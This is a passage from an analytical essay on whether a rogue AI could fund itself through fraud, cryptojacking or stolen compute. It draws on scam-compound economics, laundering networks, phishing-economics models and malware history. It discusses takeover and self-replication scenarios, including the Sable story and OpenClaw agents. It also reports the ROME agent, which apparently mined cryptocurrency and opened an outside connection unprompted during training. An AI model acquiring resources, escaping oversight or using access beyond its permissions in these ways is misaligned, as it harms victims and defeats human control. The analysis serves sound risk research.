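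Who controls the platform and the money depends partly on whom the boss trusts. Whoever tells the victim where to send a payment can divert it, so a boss has good reason to limit that job to a few people. This concern would not stop an AI that was stealing for itself. The platform may not be a serious obstacle either, since one worker had heard that a copy of a trading website, including its source code, cost little more than $200.

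Gressel and colleagues expect people to keep doing the extraction even as the earlier stages become automated. That forecast is reasonable for syndicates, which can give each job to whichever person or AI does it best. It is weaker evidence about what an AI could achieve if it had to do every job itself.

### Cash-out

Cash-out is the largest job in which AI shows little sign of replacing people. In its 2026 crime report, the cryptocurrency-tracing company Chainalysis estimates that criminals laundered more than $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, up from $10 billion in 2020. Chinese-language networks handled $16.1 billion of the 2025 total through nearly 1,800 active wallets.

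A Senate Banking Committee advisory cites a much higher estimate from the tracing company TRM, which reports that these networks processed more than $100 billion. That exceeds Chainalysis's total for all cryptocurrency laundering, so the two companies must be counting different things. Neither figure is specific to fraud, because the networks also serve hackers, illegal gambling businesses and other criminals. Chainalysis finds that the networks launder a little over 10 percent of the money stolen in romance-baiting scams, so most of it either takes other routes or hasn't been traced.

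The money-laundering networks consist of separate businesses that advertise on Telegram. Some recruit people who rent out their bank or cryptocurrency exchange accounts. Others organise groups of money mules, who pass funds through many accounts or meet customers in person to exchange cash. Online marketplaces hold payments in escrow and publish reviews of the vendors. The Record's *Chinese money launderers moved more than $16 billion of illicit crypto* describes the trade as increasingly professional.

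Ordinary software already does some of this work. Several services that deal in stolen cryptocurrency let customers exchange currencies without help from staff. At the end of 2025, these services cleared their largest transfers in an average of 1.6 minutes. But Chainalysis describes the mule and account-rental networks as "predominantly manual". One vendor accepted same-day requests only if it had enough people available, and charged about $4,220 extra for long journeys.

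An account holder mainly supplies a real name for the identity checks and takes the blame. The recruitment advertisements warn that account holders will bear all the legal consequences and financial losses if the authorities intervene. A better language model doesn't remove the need for account holders, because the job requires a legal identity and very little thought.

AI might eventually supply false identities instead. Anthropic reported in 2025 that a criminal had used Claude to build parts of a service selling synthetic identities, which are invented people with plausible personal details. It did not report whether any of these identities had passed a bank's checks. A forged identity that opens one account would be less useful than a network that can replace its accounts as banks close them.

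Tom Keatinge, a finance and security specialist at the Royal United Services Institute, told Chainalysis that the laundering networks grew out of China's limits on moving money abroad. The networks depend on matching wealthy people who want to get their money out of China with criminals in other countries who want to dispose of theirs. An AI could not easily recreate this arrangement, though it might be able to buy the service, as criminals do.

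Local protection also depends on compound managers, who secure it through relationships with officials. There is no public evidence of AI doing this. But much of this work, unlike cash-out, exists because the organisation holds hundreds of captives in a building that police could raid. A fraud without a compound would not need guards, dormitories or most of the protection.

### How far AI has taken over each job

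In the table, "done by AI now" means that AI produces the finished work in at least some operations, even if a person requests it and sends it on. For the jobs in the last column, the interviews, developers' reports and Chainalysis's account contain no evidence that AI does the work. Criminals may have automated some of these jobs without anyone reporting it.

| Stage | Done by AI now | Partly done by AI | No public evidence of AI doing it |
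|---|---|---|---|
| First contact | Writing and translating advertisements and opening messages | Talking to people who respond | Deciding alone which victims to pursue |
| Trust-building | Translating, polishing and drafting replies | Running whole conversations; video calls in which a person speaks behind a swapped face | Holding a live video call without a person |
| Extraction | Creating images of forged documents and fake trading screens | Writing demands for a human "mentor" to send | Taking a victim's savings without human help |
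| Cash-out | None reported | Building services that sell synthetic identities | Recruiting money mules; supplying bank accounts; exchanging cash |
| Running the organisation | Translating between staff; writing schedules and notices | Keeping accounts and records of victims | Controlling captive workers; securing local protection |

Whole conversations appear as partly done because Claude ran them on the dating apps without a person choosing its words. But the interviews contain no report of a romance-baiting company using AI this way throughout the weeks of trust-building.

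### The hours of work and the money kept

AI could take over most of a scam organisation's work, measured in hours. If it did all the work of the 260 junior workers in the Myanmar division, about 40 people could run an operation that now employs 300. The number might fall further, because some of those 40 manage the workforce. Gressel and colleagues think this transition is inevitable, because syndicates compete for profit and police are pressuring the compounds. The dating apps lend some support to that forecast, at least for conversation.

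Measured by whether anyone keeps the money, the remaining jobs matter much more than their share of the staff suggests. The stages of a fraud multiply rather than add up:

money kept = people contacted × share who come to trust the scammer × share of those who pay × average payment × share of the money that survives cash-out

If AI lets a syndicate with good launderers contact ten times as many people, the syndicate might earn up to ten times as much. An AI with no way to cash out would still have nothing, however many people it contacted. A syndicate can therefore profit from automating 87 percent of its jobs, while an AI acting alone needs a solution for every stage. So criminals' growing use of AI is only limited evidence that an AI could acquire resources on its own.

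An AI might be able to buy cash-out services from laundering networks. These networks advertise to strangers, their marketplaces offer escrow, and a vendor might never learn that the customer was a program. A defender of the inference could cite this, but the AI would then have human partners, so it would not count as autonomous resource acquisition. The AI would also have to pay for the service. Some vendors sell stolen cryptocurrency at 10 to 20 percent below the normal rate, which gives an idea of how much value cryptocurrency can lose because it was stolen.

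A rogue AI might also have less need to launder money than a human thief. Scammers want money they can spend on houses and cars, but an AI might mainly want computing power, which some suppliers may sell for cryptocurrency. Victims of romance-baiting scams often pay in cryptocurrency already. An exchange or supplier could still trace the funds and freeze the AI's account.

The dating-app studio largely avoided the problem by collecting many small payments through app stores and payment companies. Somebody still had to publish the apps, open the merchant accounts and hide the nature of the service from app-store reviewers. Claude helped build the apps, but the studio's staff still controlled the accounts and the income.

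## Whether acquiring resources takes only ordinary criminal skill

The claim that ordinary skill is enough for a rogue AI to acquire resources rests on an argument of its own. This ordinary-skill argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People of modest ability make a living from online fraud.
2. AI systems match or exceed those people at the tasks involved.
3. A rogue AI would therefore need no superhuman ability to fund itself.

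An AI's ability to do a fraudster's tasks shows that it could make a living from fraud only if those tasks are all that a fraudster depends on. A man who writes convincing messages may also depend on a bank account in his own name, a cousin who collects cash, and his mother letting him stay with her when he runs out of money. An AI could write better messages than he does and still fail because it lacks this other support.

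### How much ability the well-known accounts assume

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, assume far more than ordinary skill. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that people would by default lose control of a superhuman AI, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). The book includes a story about an AI called Sable, which has more than a trillion thoughts in one overnight run on 200,000 GPUs, the processors used for AI. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes a passage calculating that a person would need 14,000 years to get through those thoughts, even if each was worth only one English word.

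Only a small part of the story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is about money. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, Sable, the story's AI, steals its own weights and then gets the use of 2,000 GPUs through some combination of cryptocurrency theft, bank fraud, blackmail and diverted computing capacity. Copies of a smaller model later run scams and work as remote freelancers, using AI-generated video in job interviews.

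People already commit all of these crimes and do this kind of freelance work. In the story, though, an AI that plans far better than people do chooses among them and can switch if one fails. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the details as illustrations and present only the ending as a prediction. They compare it to playing chess against Stockfish, where a person can be sure of losing without knowing which moves the program will make. Their argument therefore depends little on whether banks could block one type of fraud or whether petty criminals earn a living.

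Holden Karnofsky's essay on Cold Takes does not assume a superhuman planner, but the AIs he describes are far more skilled than petty criminals. Each can do anything a person can do from a computer, and he suggests their skills might match those of unusually well-paid people such as scientists, software engineers and quantitative traders. He finds it hard to say how quickly they would make money, but he thinks that with enough copies they could have a "virtual economy" at least as big as the human one.

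Most of the money in Karnofsky's account comes from skilled work and trading. The AIs he describes use deception mainly to recruit human allies and to hide their activity on a company's servers. An AI might also rent computing power by posing as an ordinary customer, he says, since cloud companies don't usually ask customers to appear in person. He thinks that even in a world with very few AIs, an AI could break into enough servers to make some copies of itself and find a few allies, and that outsiders might see only a group of people renting machines for financial trading. His argument depends on professional ability and, for the largest effects, on an enormous number of copies.

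### Agents that copy a few text files

A version of the argument that assumes a level of skill much closer to the ordinary appeared in March 2026, after the open-source program OpenClaw became popular. OpenClaw turns a language model into an agent, and a few text files, totaling about 50 kilobytes, give each agent its own personality and instructions. The weights of a large model can take up a terabyte, 20 million times as much.

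Such an agent could copy itself by renting a server, installing OpenClaw, copying the text files across and starting the new agent. It would not need to steal weights, because the copy could keep using a model that a company hosts. This is called personality self-replication.

The new agent needs money to pay for its server and model. Free hosting might cover the server at first, and the agent may have its owner's card details. After that, it has to earn money. People have already tried using agents to trade on prediction markets, do gig work, apply for jobs and launch cryptocurrency tokens. Many of these attempts fail. Reports of success are hard to trust, partly because some of the people who publish them sell guides to making money with OpenClaw.

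On this view, self-funding agents could appear at a lower level of capability than an AI would need to steal its own weights. Those best at earning money and copying themselves would become more common, even if nobody intended it. The expected harm is also smaller. The agents might run cryptocurrency scams, send phishing emails and use up other people's computing power. They would be most like computer viruses, which cost a lot of money and are hard to eradicate but do not threaten civilisation.

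Critics object that capable models are expensive. An OpenClaw agent that can carry out long tasks needs a leading model and must give it a long record of its earlier work. A scam might cover the bill, but the agent would also have to find a supplier willing to take its cryptocurrency without asking questions, and there may not be many. The leading models of early 2026 also tended to wait for permission before acting and were unlikely to commit crimes to keep themselves running.

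Whether these objections hold depends on the model. Anyone can remove the safeguards from an openly available model and run it on their own hardware. One forecast from the time of the debate was that open models would match the leading models of early 2026 within six to nine months, or by about the end of that year. Cheap, compliant models would make it easier for an agent to support itself by fraud. They would also make fraud cheaper for every human criminal, which probably matters a great deal given the economics of cybercrime.

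### Why easy fraud pays badly

In *A Profitless Endeavor* (2008), Microsoft researchers Cormac Herley and Dinei Florêncio argue that phishing is a poor way to earn money because it is so easy. They borrowed their model from the economics of fishing. Nobody can close off the sea, so more boats keep arriving for as long as fishing pays better than other work. The model treats phishing the same way, since nobody can keep new phishers from targeting the same victims.

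Suppose, for example, that people in one region lose $1 million a month to a simple fraud, however many fraudsters there are. With 100 fraudsters, each makes $10,000 a month. That attracts people who could earn $2,000 a month in an ordinary job, and they keep joining until there are 500 fraudsters making $2,000 each, when fraud pays no better than the job.

Then someone writes a program that makes the fraud easier, so that people who could earn only $500 a month elsewhere can do it too. They join until there are 2,000 fraudsters making $500 a month each, and those who could earn $2,000 in a job quit the fraud. By making the fraud easier, the program has cut the average fraudster's income by three quarters.

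In Herley and Florêncio's model, people stop joining when

total takings ÷ total effort = cost of one unit of effort

The cost includes equipment, but for most fraudsters it is mainly the pay they could have earned doing something else. Fraudsters also earn less in the model than in the example, because the pool of money shrinks as victims lose some of it and become more careful with the rest. If so many attempts reduced the total takings in the example to $600,000, the 2,000 fraudsters would make only $300 each.

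Herley and Florêncio estimated that US phishing victims lost about $61 million a year. They assumed that 0.37 percent of 165 million internet users typed a password into a fake site each year, that criminals got into half of those accounts, and that each of these victims lost $200. Another team had counted about 113,000 participants in an online market for stolen data. If they shared the $61 million equally, each would have made about $540 a year.

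That figure is very rough. The $200 is the median loss from a survey in which the average loss was $886. Herley and Florêncio distrusted the average because a few extreme answers could have inflated it. If those answers were accurate, the total would be about $270 million and each participant's share about $2,400. The 113,000 participants may also have included people who used several names or never sent a phishing email. Either way, the average phisher would not have made a living in the United States.

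The same model explains how a type of crime can stay common even when it pays poorly. Stories of easy money bring in newcomers, who replace the people leaving, and experienced criminals may earn more by selling tools to the newcomers than by using the tools themselves. So even if many AI agents were attempting scams, that would not show that the scams earned enough to cover the cost of running the agents.

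### What large loss totals say about a fraudster's income

In *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, Florêncio and Herley argue that many of the multibillion-dollar estimates of cybercrime losses that seem to contradict this come from a handful of survey answers. In a survey of 1,000 people, one person's claim to have lost $50,000 raises the average loss by $50, which adds $10 billion to the estimate for a population of 200 million. Researchers on the US Federal Trade Commission's 2006 identity theft survey discarded two doubtful answers that would have added $37.3 billion to the total and tripled it.

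Survey errors tend to overstate losses because a respondent can exaggerate a loss without limit but cannot report one below zero. A reader of *Cybercrime as a Tragedy of the Commons* (2012), a post on the security blog schneier.com, pointed out that someone who hides a $25,000 loss cancels out someone who invents one, but respondents cannot hide more than they lost. A small survey can also underestimate losses if it misses the few people with very large ones.

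Florêncio and Herley noted in a newspaper article, *The Cybercrime Wave That Wasn't* (2012), that estimates of annual cybercrime losses ranged from billions of dollars to nearly $1 trillion. *Sizing cybercrime* (2015) reviewed the academic and commercial literature and still found no reliable, consistent data over time.

The FBI's recent totals do not have the same flaw, because IC3 adds up the losses reported in complaints rather than extrapolating from a small sample. But a few large losses can still dominate the totals. In one older set of IC3 figures, the average loss was $5,580 and the median was $575, so a fraudster who finds a typical victim gets something closer to $575.

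Herley and Florêncio's model also led them to expect total phishing losses to fall as technology made phishing easier. That prediction looks doubtful for fraud as a whole, because reported losses to all internet crime have risen about fivefold since 2020. Criminals may have found new groups of victims, or developed frauds that are harder to copy than a phishing email. The rise doesn't show that the average fraudster earns more, because there may also be many more fraudsters.

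In this model, high incomes can last only if something keeps competitors out. In romance-baiting scams, that could be access to reliable money launderers, protection from local officials or the money to run a compound. Junior workers do most of the talking in these scams but receive little of the proceeds. Competition should push down the returns of any fraud that needs only ordinary skill, so if a fraud keeps paying well, its organisers probably have something that competitors can't easily get. A rogue AI might not be able to get it either, which is a problem for the argument that ordinary skill is enough.

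The premise is therefore true in a weak form, which is that people of modest ability do take money from strangers, and some may live on it where wages are low. The evidence doesn't show that ordinary skill normally produces a comfortable income.

### What a criminal has besides skill

AI systems already do some of the tasks in fraud well, such as writing messages, translating them and keeping a conversation going for a week. But an ordinary criminal also has advantages that come from being a person rather than from skill. He has a body, a legal identity and associates, and he can survive long periods without income.

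An ordinary criminal has a body, so he can collect a parcel, visit a bank branch or hand over cash. His legal identity lets him open an account and sign a lease. His associates vouch for him, warn him about bad suppliers and lend him money. Newcomers without such associates are likely to buy overpriced or useless criminal tools, and a rogue AI would start out as a newcomer.

Cryptocurrency removes part of this disadvantage. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency* (2025) explains that an address for holding cryptocurrency requires only a pair of cryptographic keys, which a program can generate. No bank has to approve the holder. An AI could therefore receive and store money without a legal identity, although it would still need someone to sell it computing power.

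In the conference talk *Everything You Know About Password-Stealing Is Wrong*, Herley argued that criminals have plenty of stolen passwords but find it extremely hard to empty the accounts. He was describing thieves who break into accounts. In many AI-enabled frauds, victims make the payment themselves, so the thief avoids that obstacle but still needs somewhere safe to receive the money.

The ability to survive setbacks may matter as much as criminal skill. An AI agent stops running if it cannot pay for its server, whereas a human fraudster who earns nothing for six months can take a job or live with relatives. One who goes to prison can start again after his release, using what he has learned.

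Suppose an agent costs $10 a day to run and begins with $100. Each day it has a 1 percent chance of stealing $1,500, so it makes $15 a day on average, more than it costs to run. But its $100 lasts only ten days, and it has about a 90 percent chance of stealing nothing in that time. It will probably shut down even though its fraud is profitable on average, whereas a person with the same odds could keep trying.

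### Many copies, any language and very low pay

A defender of the argument can answer that an AI has advantages no criminal has, the most important being that it can run many copies of itself. If 100 of the agents in the last example pooled their money, they would start with $10,000, spend $1,000 a day and make an average of one theft a day. Their chance of ever running out of money would be less than 1 percent, because one agent's success would cover the others' expenses.

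That result depends on the thefts being independent. Copies of one agent are likely to write similar messages and use the same suppliers, so a bank or hosting company that learns to recognise one copy may be able to stop them all. A hundred unrelated human criminals would not all fail at once for the same reason. The group also needs $10,000 to start, and the single agent had only $100.

Human scammers already use language models to translate, which reduces the advantage an AI would gain from knowing many languages. An AI could approach people in countries where few fraudsters speak the language, and it would have little competition there at first, but human scammers can reach the same victims.

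An AI could also accept returns that no person would, because it doesn't need food or rent. In the earlier example, people stopped joining the fraud once each fraudster made only $500 a month. The fraud would still be profitable for an agent that costs $100 a month to run, and such agents could drive out the human fraudsters. This is the strongest of the replies, because the low returns in Herley and Florêncio's model would give AI an advantage over people.

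The opening may not stay profitable for long. In the model, whoever first adopts a cheaper method profits well until others adopt it. A rogue AI would have to compete with criminals who use the same AI models, and possibly with other rogue AIs. If agents kept joining until 10,000 of them shared the $1 million, each would make $100 a month and spend it all on operating costs. Herley told Dark Reading, in *Phishing A Low-Paying, Low-Skills Job*, that more automation lowers both the barrier to entry and the return, and his reasoning applies to programs as well as people.

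### Ability and the surrounding environment

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, reject treating AI as a separate species that is highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent. They distinguish what a system can do from the power it has, which they argue depends on its environment as well as its ability. The list of things a criminal has besides skill fits this view.

If two agents run on the same model, they would get the same score on a test of the model's skill. But if one has a funded cloud account and permission to make payments, and the other has only a chat window, only the first could pay for its own server. In slides on the essay, Narayanan makes the related point that evaluations of a model don't tell us whether an ordinary product built on it will be useful.

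A comparison between an AI's skill and a petty criminal's also has to account for their circumstances. The same model needs less skill to acquire resources if banks, cloud companies and employers give AI agents their own accounts and spending limits, and more if they tie every payment to a person who is accountable for it.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that Narayanan and Kapoor move too quickly from claiming that AI's effects will arrive gradually to claiming that AI is like earlier technologies. Karnofsky's account suggests another reply. He expects businesses to put AI systems throughout the economy to make money, so AIs would have much of the access they need without having to steal it. Yudkowsky and Soares would add that a superior mind can change its environment, as Sable does when it recruits people and corrupts its rivals' work.

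Both replies are reasonable, but they replace the argument from ordinary criminal skill with a different one. Companies hand over the access in Karnofsky's case, and Sable is much more capable than any criminal. Neither reply shows that an AI with a petty fraudster's skills but not his circumstances could support itself.

### Surviving on small sums, or growing

It is fairly plausible that a rogue AI could keep itself running on small sums. A small agent that rents its model has low running costs, can hold cryptocurrency without a bank and can continue a fraud that most people would abandon as a waste of time. It would need enough money in reserve to survive a run of bad luck, a supplier that accepts its money and enough reliability to avoid expensive mistakes. It is uncertain whether an AI could meet these conditions, but none of them requires it to be cleverer than a person.

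The same premises give much weaker support to the claim that a rogue AI could grow. Suppose that it makes $10,000 a month from one kind of fraud, and each copy of it costs $100 a month to run. That income pays for 100 copies. If the AI adds 100 more, its costs double but its income does not, because the copies increasingly contact people whom the first 100 have already contacted. To keep growing, the AI has to find new victims or new frauds faster than its competitors do, which takes more than ordinary criminal skill.

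A single large theft could change this. Herley and Florêncio quote an economist's remark that the only fisherman who gets rich is the one who makes a lucky catch. An AI with thousands of copies would have thousands of chances at one. The money taken from Arup would cover a $100 monthly bill for more than 21,000 years. But a theft of that size requires accounts that can receive the money, and it attracts investigators who would ignore a $500 loss.

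The two outcomes also pose very different dangers. The agents that resemble computer viruses only need to survive, while Karnofsky's AIs need to grow until they rival the human economy, and he relies on professional work for that growth. Evidence that unskilled people can make a little money from fraud is much better evidence that AIs would be a persistent nuisance than that an AI would get rich.

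## Botnets, cryptojacking and ransomware before generative AI

Criminals were making money from self-spreading malware long before language models existed. This malware follows fixed instructions and has no understanding of its victims. Its history shows how much of the work of acquiring money and computing power requires no intelligence, and which parts people continued to do themselves.

A botnet is a collection of infected computers controlled by a remote operator, usually without their owners' knowledge. The operator can use the machines to send spam, rent access to them to other criminals, or steal from their users' bank accounts. In cryptojacking, infected machines mine cryptocurrency by doing calculations that help secure a currency's ledger and are rewarded with coins. The criminal keeps the coins, while the victim pays for the electricity. Ransomware makes a victim's files unreadable,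 steals copies of them, or both, and its operators demand payment to restore the files or keep them private.

### What a spam botnet earned

In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) measured how often spam led to a sale by infiltrating Storm, a botnet that was already advertising an online pharmacy. They changed the links in a small share of its messages so that readers who clicked reached the researchers' own copy of the shop. The copy could not take names or card numbers, so a "sale" in the study means an attempt to buy.

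According to the study, as quoted in SitePoint's *Spam ROI* (2008), almost 350 million emails sent over 26 days produced only 28 sales. That is one sale for every 12.5 million emails. Advertising by post gets a response from about 2 percent of recipients, according to figures cited by Kanich and colleagues.

Spam could survive such a rate because sending it cost so little. A campaign makes a profit as long as

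share of messages that lead to a sale × profit per sale > cost of sending one message

The sales averaged about $100, according to the Computer Crime Research Center, and online pharmacies paid roughly 40 to 50 percent of each sale to whoever brought in the customer. At $50 per sale, a million emails earned the sender about $4. Kanich and colleagues cite an estimate that hiring someone to send a million emails cost just under $80. A spammer who paid close to that would have lost most of the money, so the campaign made sense mainly for people who controlled hijacked machines and did not have to pay for them.

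*Value of spam* (2008) covers only about 1.5 percent of the Storm botnet's messages. Scaling up its result gives sales of about $7,000 a day for the whole botnet, or $2.6 million a year. The figure most accounts repeat, $3.5 million, assumes that Storm sent pharmacy spam without a break. Both estimates are based on 28 sales, a number that could easily have been 20 or 40 by chance. Even so, they are hundreds of times smaller than the earnings claimed by IBM's Joshua Corman, whom the paper quotes as saying that Storm's spam was earning "millions and millions of dollars every day".

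Much of the Storm botnet ran without supervision. A newly infected machine tested its own connection and became either a relay for orders or a sender of spam. Senders fetched lists of email addresses, generated a different message for each one and reported which deliveries had failed. But the orders came from a few master servers that Kanich and colleagues thought the operator probably managed directly. People also redesigned the software when defences changed. Spammers moved to botnets when email providers began to block the addresses that spam came from, and made every message different when filters began to recognise repeated text.

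Bank theft brought in far more per machine. In 2014 the US Justice Department estimated that Gameover Zeus, a botnet of 500,000 to 1 million computers, had caused more than $100 million in losses. The malware captured passwords automatically, but the criminals relied on money mules to receive the stolen funds.

### Cryptojacking without a victim's consent

Cryptocurrency mining can produce income without anyone having to buy something, be deceived or approve a payment. The income arrives as cryptocurrency, which a program can hold without a bank.

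In January 2018, the security company Proofpoint described Smominru, one of the largest mining botnets. It had infected more than 526,000 Windows computers and mined about 8,900 coins of Monero, a cryptocurrency designed to be hard to trace. The coins were then worth between $2.8 million and $3.6 million, or $5 to $7 per machine. The botnet mined about 24 more coins each day, worth about $8,500, or less than 2 cents per machine. By the end of that year, the price of Monero had fallen to around $50, and the same output would have been worth about $1,200 a day.

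Among older malware, cryptojacking came closest to acquiring resources on its own, because a simple program obtained something of value without deceiving anyone about a payment. But it still relied on its operators when something went wrong. Proofpoint persuaded a mining pool, a service through which miners combine their work and share the coins, to block the account that the Smominru botnet was using. The operators registered new internet addresses and began mining to another account, but they appeared to lose about a third of the botnet.

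### Ransomware with and without negotiators

In May 2017 the ransomware WannaCry spread from one Windows computer to the next without anyone opening an attachment. It reached more than 200,000 machines in about 150 countries within days and demanded $300 in bitcoin from each victim, rising to $600. Victims made fewer than 400 payments, which were worth about $140,000 when the operators moved the money that August, or about 70 cents per infected machine.

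Poor design explains part of this. Victims paid into three shared accounts, so the operators could not easily tell who had paid, and people soon heard that paying did not bring the files back. A British researcher also stopped most of the spread by registering an internet address that the program checked before it ran. The US and UK governments blamed North Korea for the attack, and money may not have been its main purpose.

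WannaCry is therefore a poor test of what automated extortion can earn. CryptoLocker, which also charged a fixed price but had a working payment system, earned much more in 2013 and 2014, with estimates ranging from about $3 million to $27 million.

Criminals made more money once they chose their victims and negotiated with them. In much of today's trade, developers rent ransomware to affiliates, who break into companies and share the ransom with the developers. Chainalysis reported a 53 percent gap between what attackers demanded and what victims paid in the second half of 2024. Final payments were typically between $150,000 and $250,000, so a single one could exceed WannaCry's total proceeds.

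Ransomware victims paid about $820 million in 2025, according to Chainalysis figures reported in The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. Chainalysis expects the total to reach $900 million as it identifies more payments. The drop in the headline comes from comparing the early count for 2025 with a revised count of $892 million for 2024. The first count for 2024 was $813 million, so payments may not have fallen, although they were still well below the $1.25 billion paid in 2023.

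Ransomware gangs claimed 50 percent more attacks in 2025, but total payments stayed roughly level, so the average claimed attack brought in about a third less. Only 28 percent of victims paid, the lowest share on record. Gangs sometimes invent victims, so the number of attacks is uncertain, but the figures fit Herley and Florêncio's argument that newcomers to an easy crime reduce everyone's income from it.

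Criminals known as initial access brokers sell entry to companies they have already hacked. The average price fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026. The Record reports that Chainalysis traced about $14 million in payments to these brokers in 2025, less than 2 percent of what victims paid in ransoms. Some brokers probably receive money that Chainalysis cannot see, but most of the income appears to go to the people who use the access to extort victims.

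### Repairs after a takedown

Emotet began in 2014 as a program for stealing from bank accounts and grew into a botnet whose operators sold other criminals, including ransomware gangs, access to infected computers. In January 2021, police forces from eight countries seized its servers and redirected the infected machines to their own servers. Emotet had infected more than 1.6 million computers in the previous ten months. That April, the police used their control of the network to remove Emotet from the machines that still had it.

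Criminals, not the malware itself, brought the Emotet botnet back in November 2021 by installing a new version on computers that another botnet, TrickBot, already controlled. They needed Emotet's code, new servers and a working relationship with whoever ran TrickBot. Emotet survived because the people behind it, or others with access to their work, were still free and thought it worth rebuilding.

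Malware can also keep spreading after its operators abandon it, without earning them anything. Conficker, which infected millions of Windows computers starting in 2008, was still on hundreds of thousands of them years after its operators had stopped using it. Without new instructions, it only kept looking for more machines to infect.

Ransomware groups recover much as Emotet did. After British and US police disrupted the gang LockBit in early 2024, the ransom payments it received fell by about 79 percent in the second half of the year. A new group, RansomHub, took in many of the people who had worked with LockBit and another failed gang, and its ransomware was among the ten highest-earning types within the group's first year. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q1 2026* describes a recurring pattern in which surviving groups absorb the affiliates who scatter after police action.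 The ten largest groups accounted for 71 percent of the victims listed on gangs' websites in the first quarter of 2026, up from 57 percent in the third quarter of 2025.

| Job | Who or what did it before generative AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spreading to new machines | Software | WannaCry reached more than 200,000 computers |
| Earning or collecting | Mostly software | Smominru's machines mined coins unattended |
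| Choosing valuable victims | People | Ransomware affiliates look for companies that can afford to pay |
| Negotiating | People | Attackers settled for about half of what they had demanded |
| Repairs after a takedown | People | Criminals rebuilt Emotet through TrickBot |
| Cash-out | People, helped by some automated services | Gameover Zeus depended on money mules |

### Stealing computing power directly

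An AI that wants money only to pay for computing power could steal the computing power instead. It would then have no proceeds to cash out and would not have to persuade a supplier to accept suspect cryptocurrency.

METR (2026), the evaluation organisation whose 2023 report defined autonomous replication, disclosed on 31 August that attackers had stolen one of its API keys in March. An API key is a code that lets software use an AI company's models, with the use charged to the key's owner. A METR researcher had been running AI agents on a personal cloud server, and a fault in an app written with AI had left the server open to the public for several days. The attackers found the server and prompted an agent on it to reveal the key. Over three weeks, they used credits worth about $600,000.

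The models' developer had given METR those credits for free, so METR did not lose $600,000, and the thieves could not necessarily have resold them for that much. The free supply also helped to hide the theft, because METR received no bill and could not set a spending limit on the key. Its staff were accustomed to very heavy usage and to frequent error messages, many of which meant nothing.

Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026) reports that a development company in Mexico incurred $82,314 in AI charges over roughly two days in February 2026 after someone compromised its API key. The company normally spent about $180 a month on AI.

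METR attributes the theft to outside attackers and distinguishes it from cases of AI agents hacking during evaluations. It does not describe what the attackers did with the models. For a rogue AI running on a company's hosted model, a stolen key would cover what may be its largest expense. The AI could not save this access for later, and it would have to keep finding new keys as their owners or the AI company cancelled them. The company hosting the model would also hold records of everything the AI did. An AI running on its own copy of its weights would need to steal the use of suitable processors, and most of the home and office computers in a botnet like Smominru could not run a large model.

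### The ROME case

In March 2026, news outlets reported that an AI agent called ROME had begun mining cryptocurrency without being told to. A team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba had built ROME for programming tasks and trained it partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a reward.

*Let It Flow* (2025), the developers' technical paper, describes the incident in a few paragraphs. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of suspicious traffic from their training servers, including attempts to reach the internal network and patterns typical of cryptocurrency mining. They first suspected a configuration error or an outside intruder. But the alerts came back during several runs, at times when the agent was using tools and executing code. The developers found in the logs that the agent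 had started the actions that led to the traffic.

In what the researchers call the most striking instance, the agent opened a connection from an Alibaba server to an outside computer. This type of connection can let someone control the server remotely. The researchers also report that processors meant for training were mining cryptocurrency. Neither action was requested in the task prompts or needed for the tasks.

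The public evidence consists almost entirely of this account. The developers did not publish the logs, and the passage does not specify which coin was mined, how much or for how long. Axios reported in *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) that the developers and Alibaba did not immediately respond to its questions. The OECD's incident monitor entry, *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling* (2026), is an AI-generated summary of press coverage, so it is not separate confirmation.

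An outsider may have been responsible for the mining. A commenter on *sfv's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggested that the agent had installed a malicious software package. Programming agents often download other people's code, and if a package contained a hidden mining program, the logs would still show that the agent had started the command that led to the mining. The same commenter pointed out that a connection from Alibaba's cloud to an outside computer would be of little use to an agent already working inside that cloud, but very useful to an intruder. The developers have seen the logs, so their reading deserves some weight, but the match in timing they report does not rule out this explanation.

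It is also unclear which model was involved. The developers describe the incident in their discussion of preparing training data, when they were generating example runs, but they attribute the behaviour to reinforcement learning. Other models, including Claude and a larger model from Alibaba's Qwen family, produced many of the example runs used to train ROME, so the agent that set off the alarms may have been one of those models.

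The account also doesn't establish a motive. The developers quote no reasoning in which the agent decided that it needed money. They call the actions "instrumental side effects" of tool use, which could mean that the agent sought resources for its task or only that the behaviour was a by-product of training. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) connects the case to "convergent instrumental goals", the idea that certain things, such as money and computing power, would be useful to AIs with very different aims.

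If the account of ROME is right, no person gave the agent the idea of mining cryptocurrency, so the case is evidence about propensity, which AI-enabled fraud cannot provide. It adds little evidence of ability, since much simpler programs had been mining on other people's machines for years, and the developers had already given the agent access to the processors it used. The account does not show who would have received the coins, or that the agent kept or spent any, so the case falls well short of autonomous resource acquisition.

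### Whether language models remove the old limits

The history of malware makes recent AI-enabled frauds weaker evidence that an AI could acquire money on its own. By 2018, programs with no understanding of what they were doing had already mined millions of dollars' worth of cryptocurrency and collected ransoms. Anyone who knew this should have expected more capable software to be useful to thieves, so another AI-assisted theft should change their estimate very little. The same history also makes the conclusion somewhat more plausible even before considering the recent frauds. The Smominru botnet made money without having to deceive people in conversation, so an AI might not need to be good at deception either.

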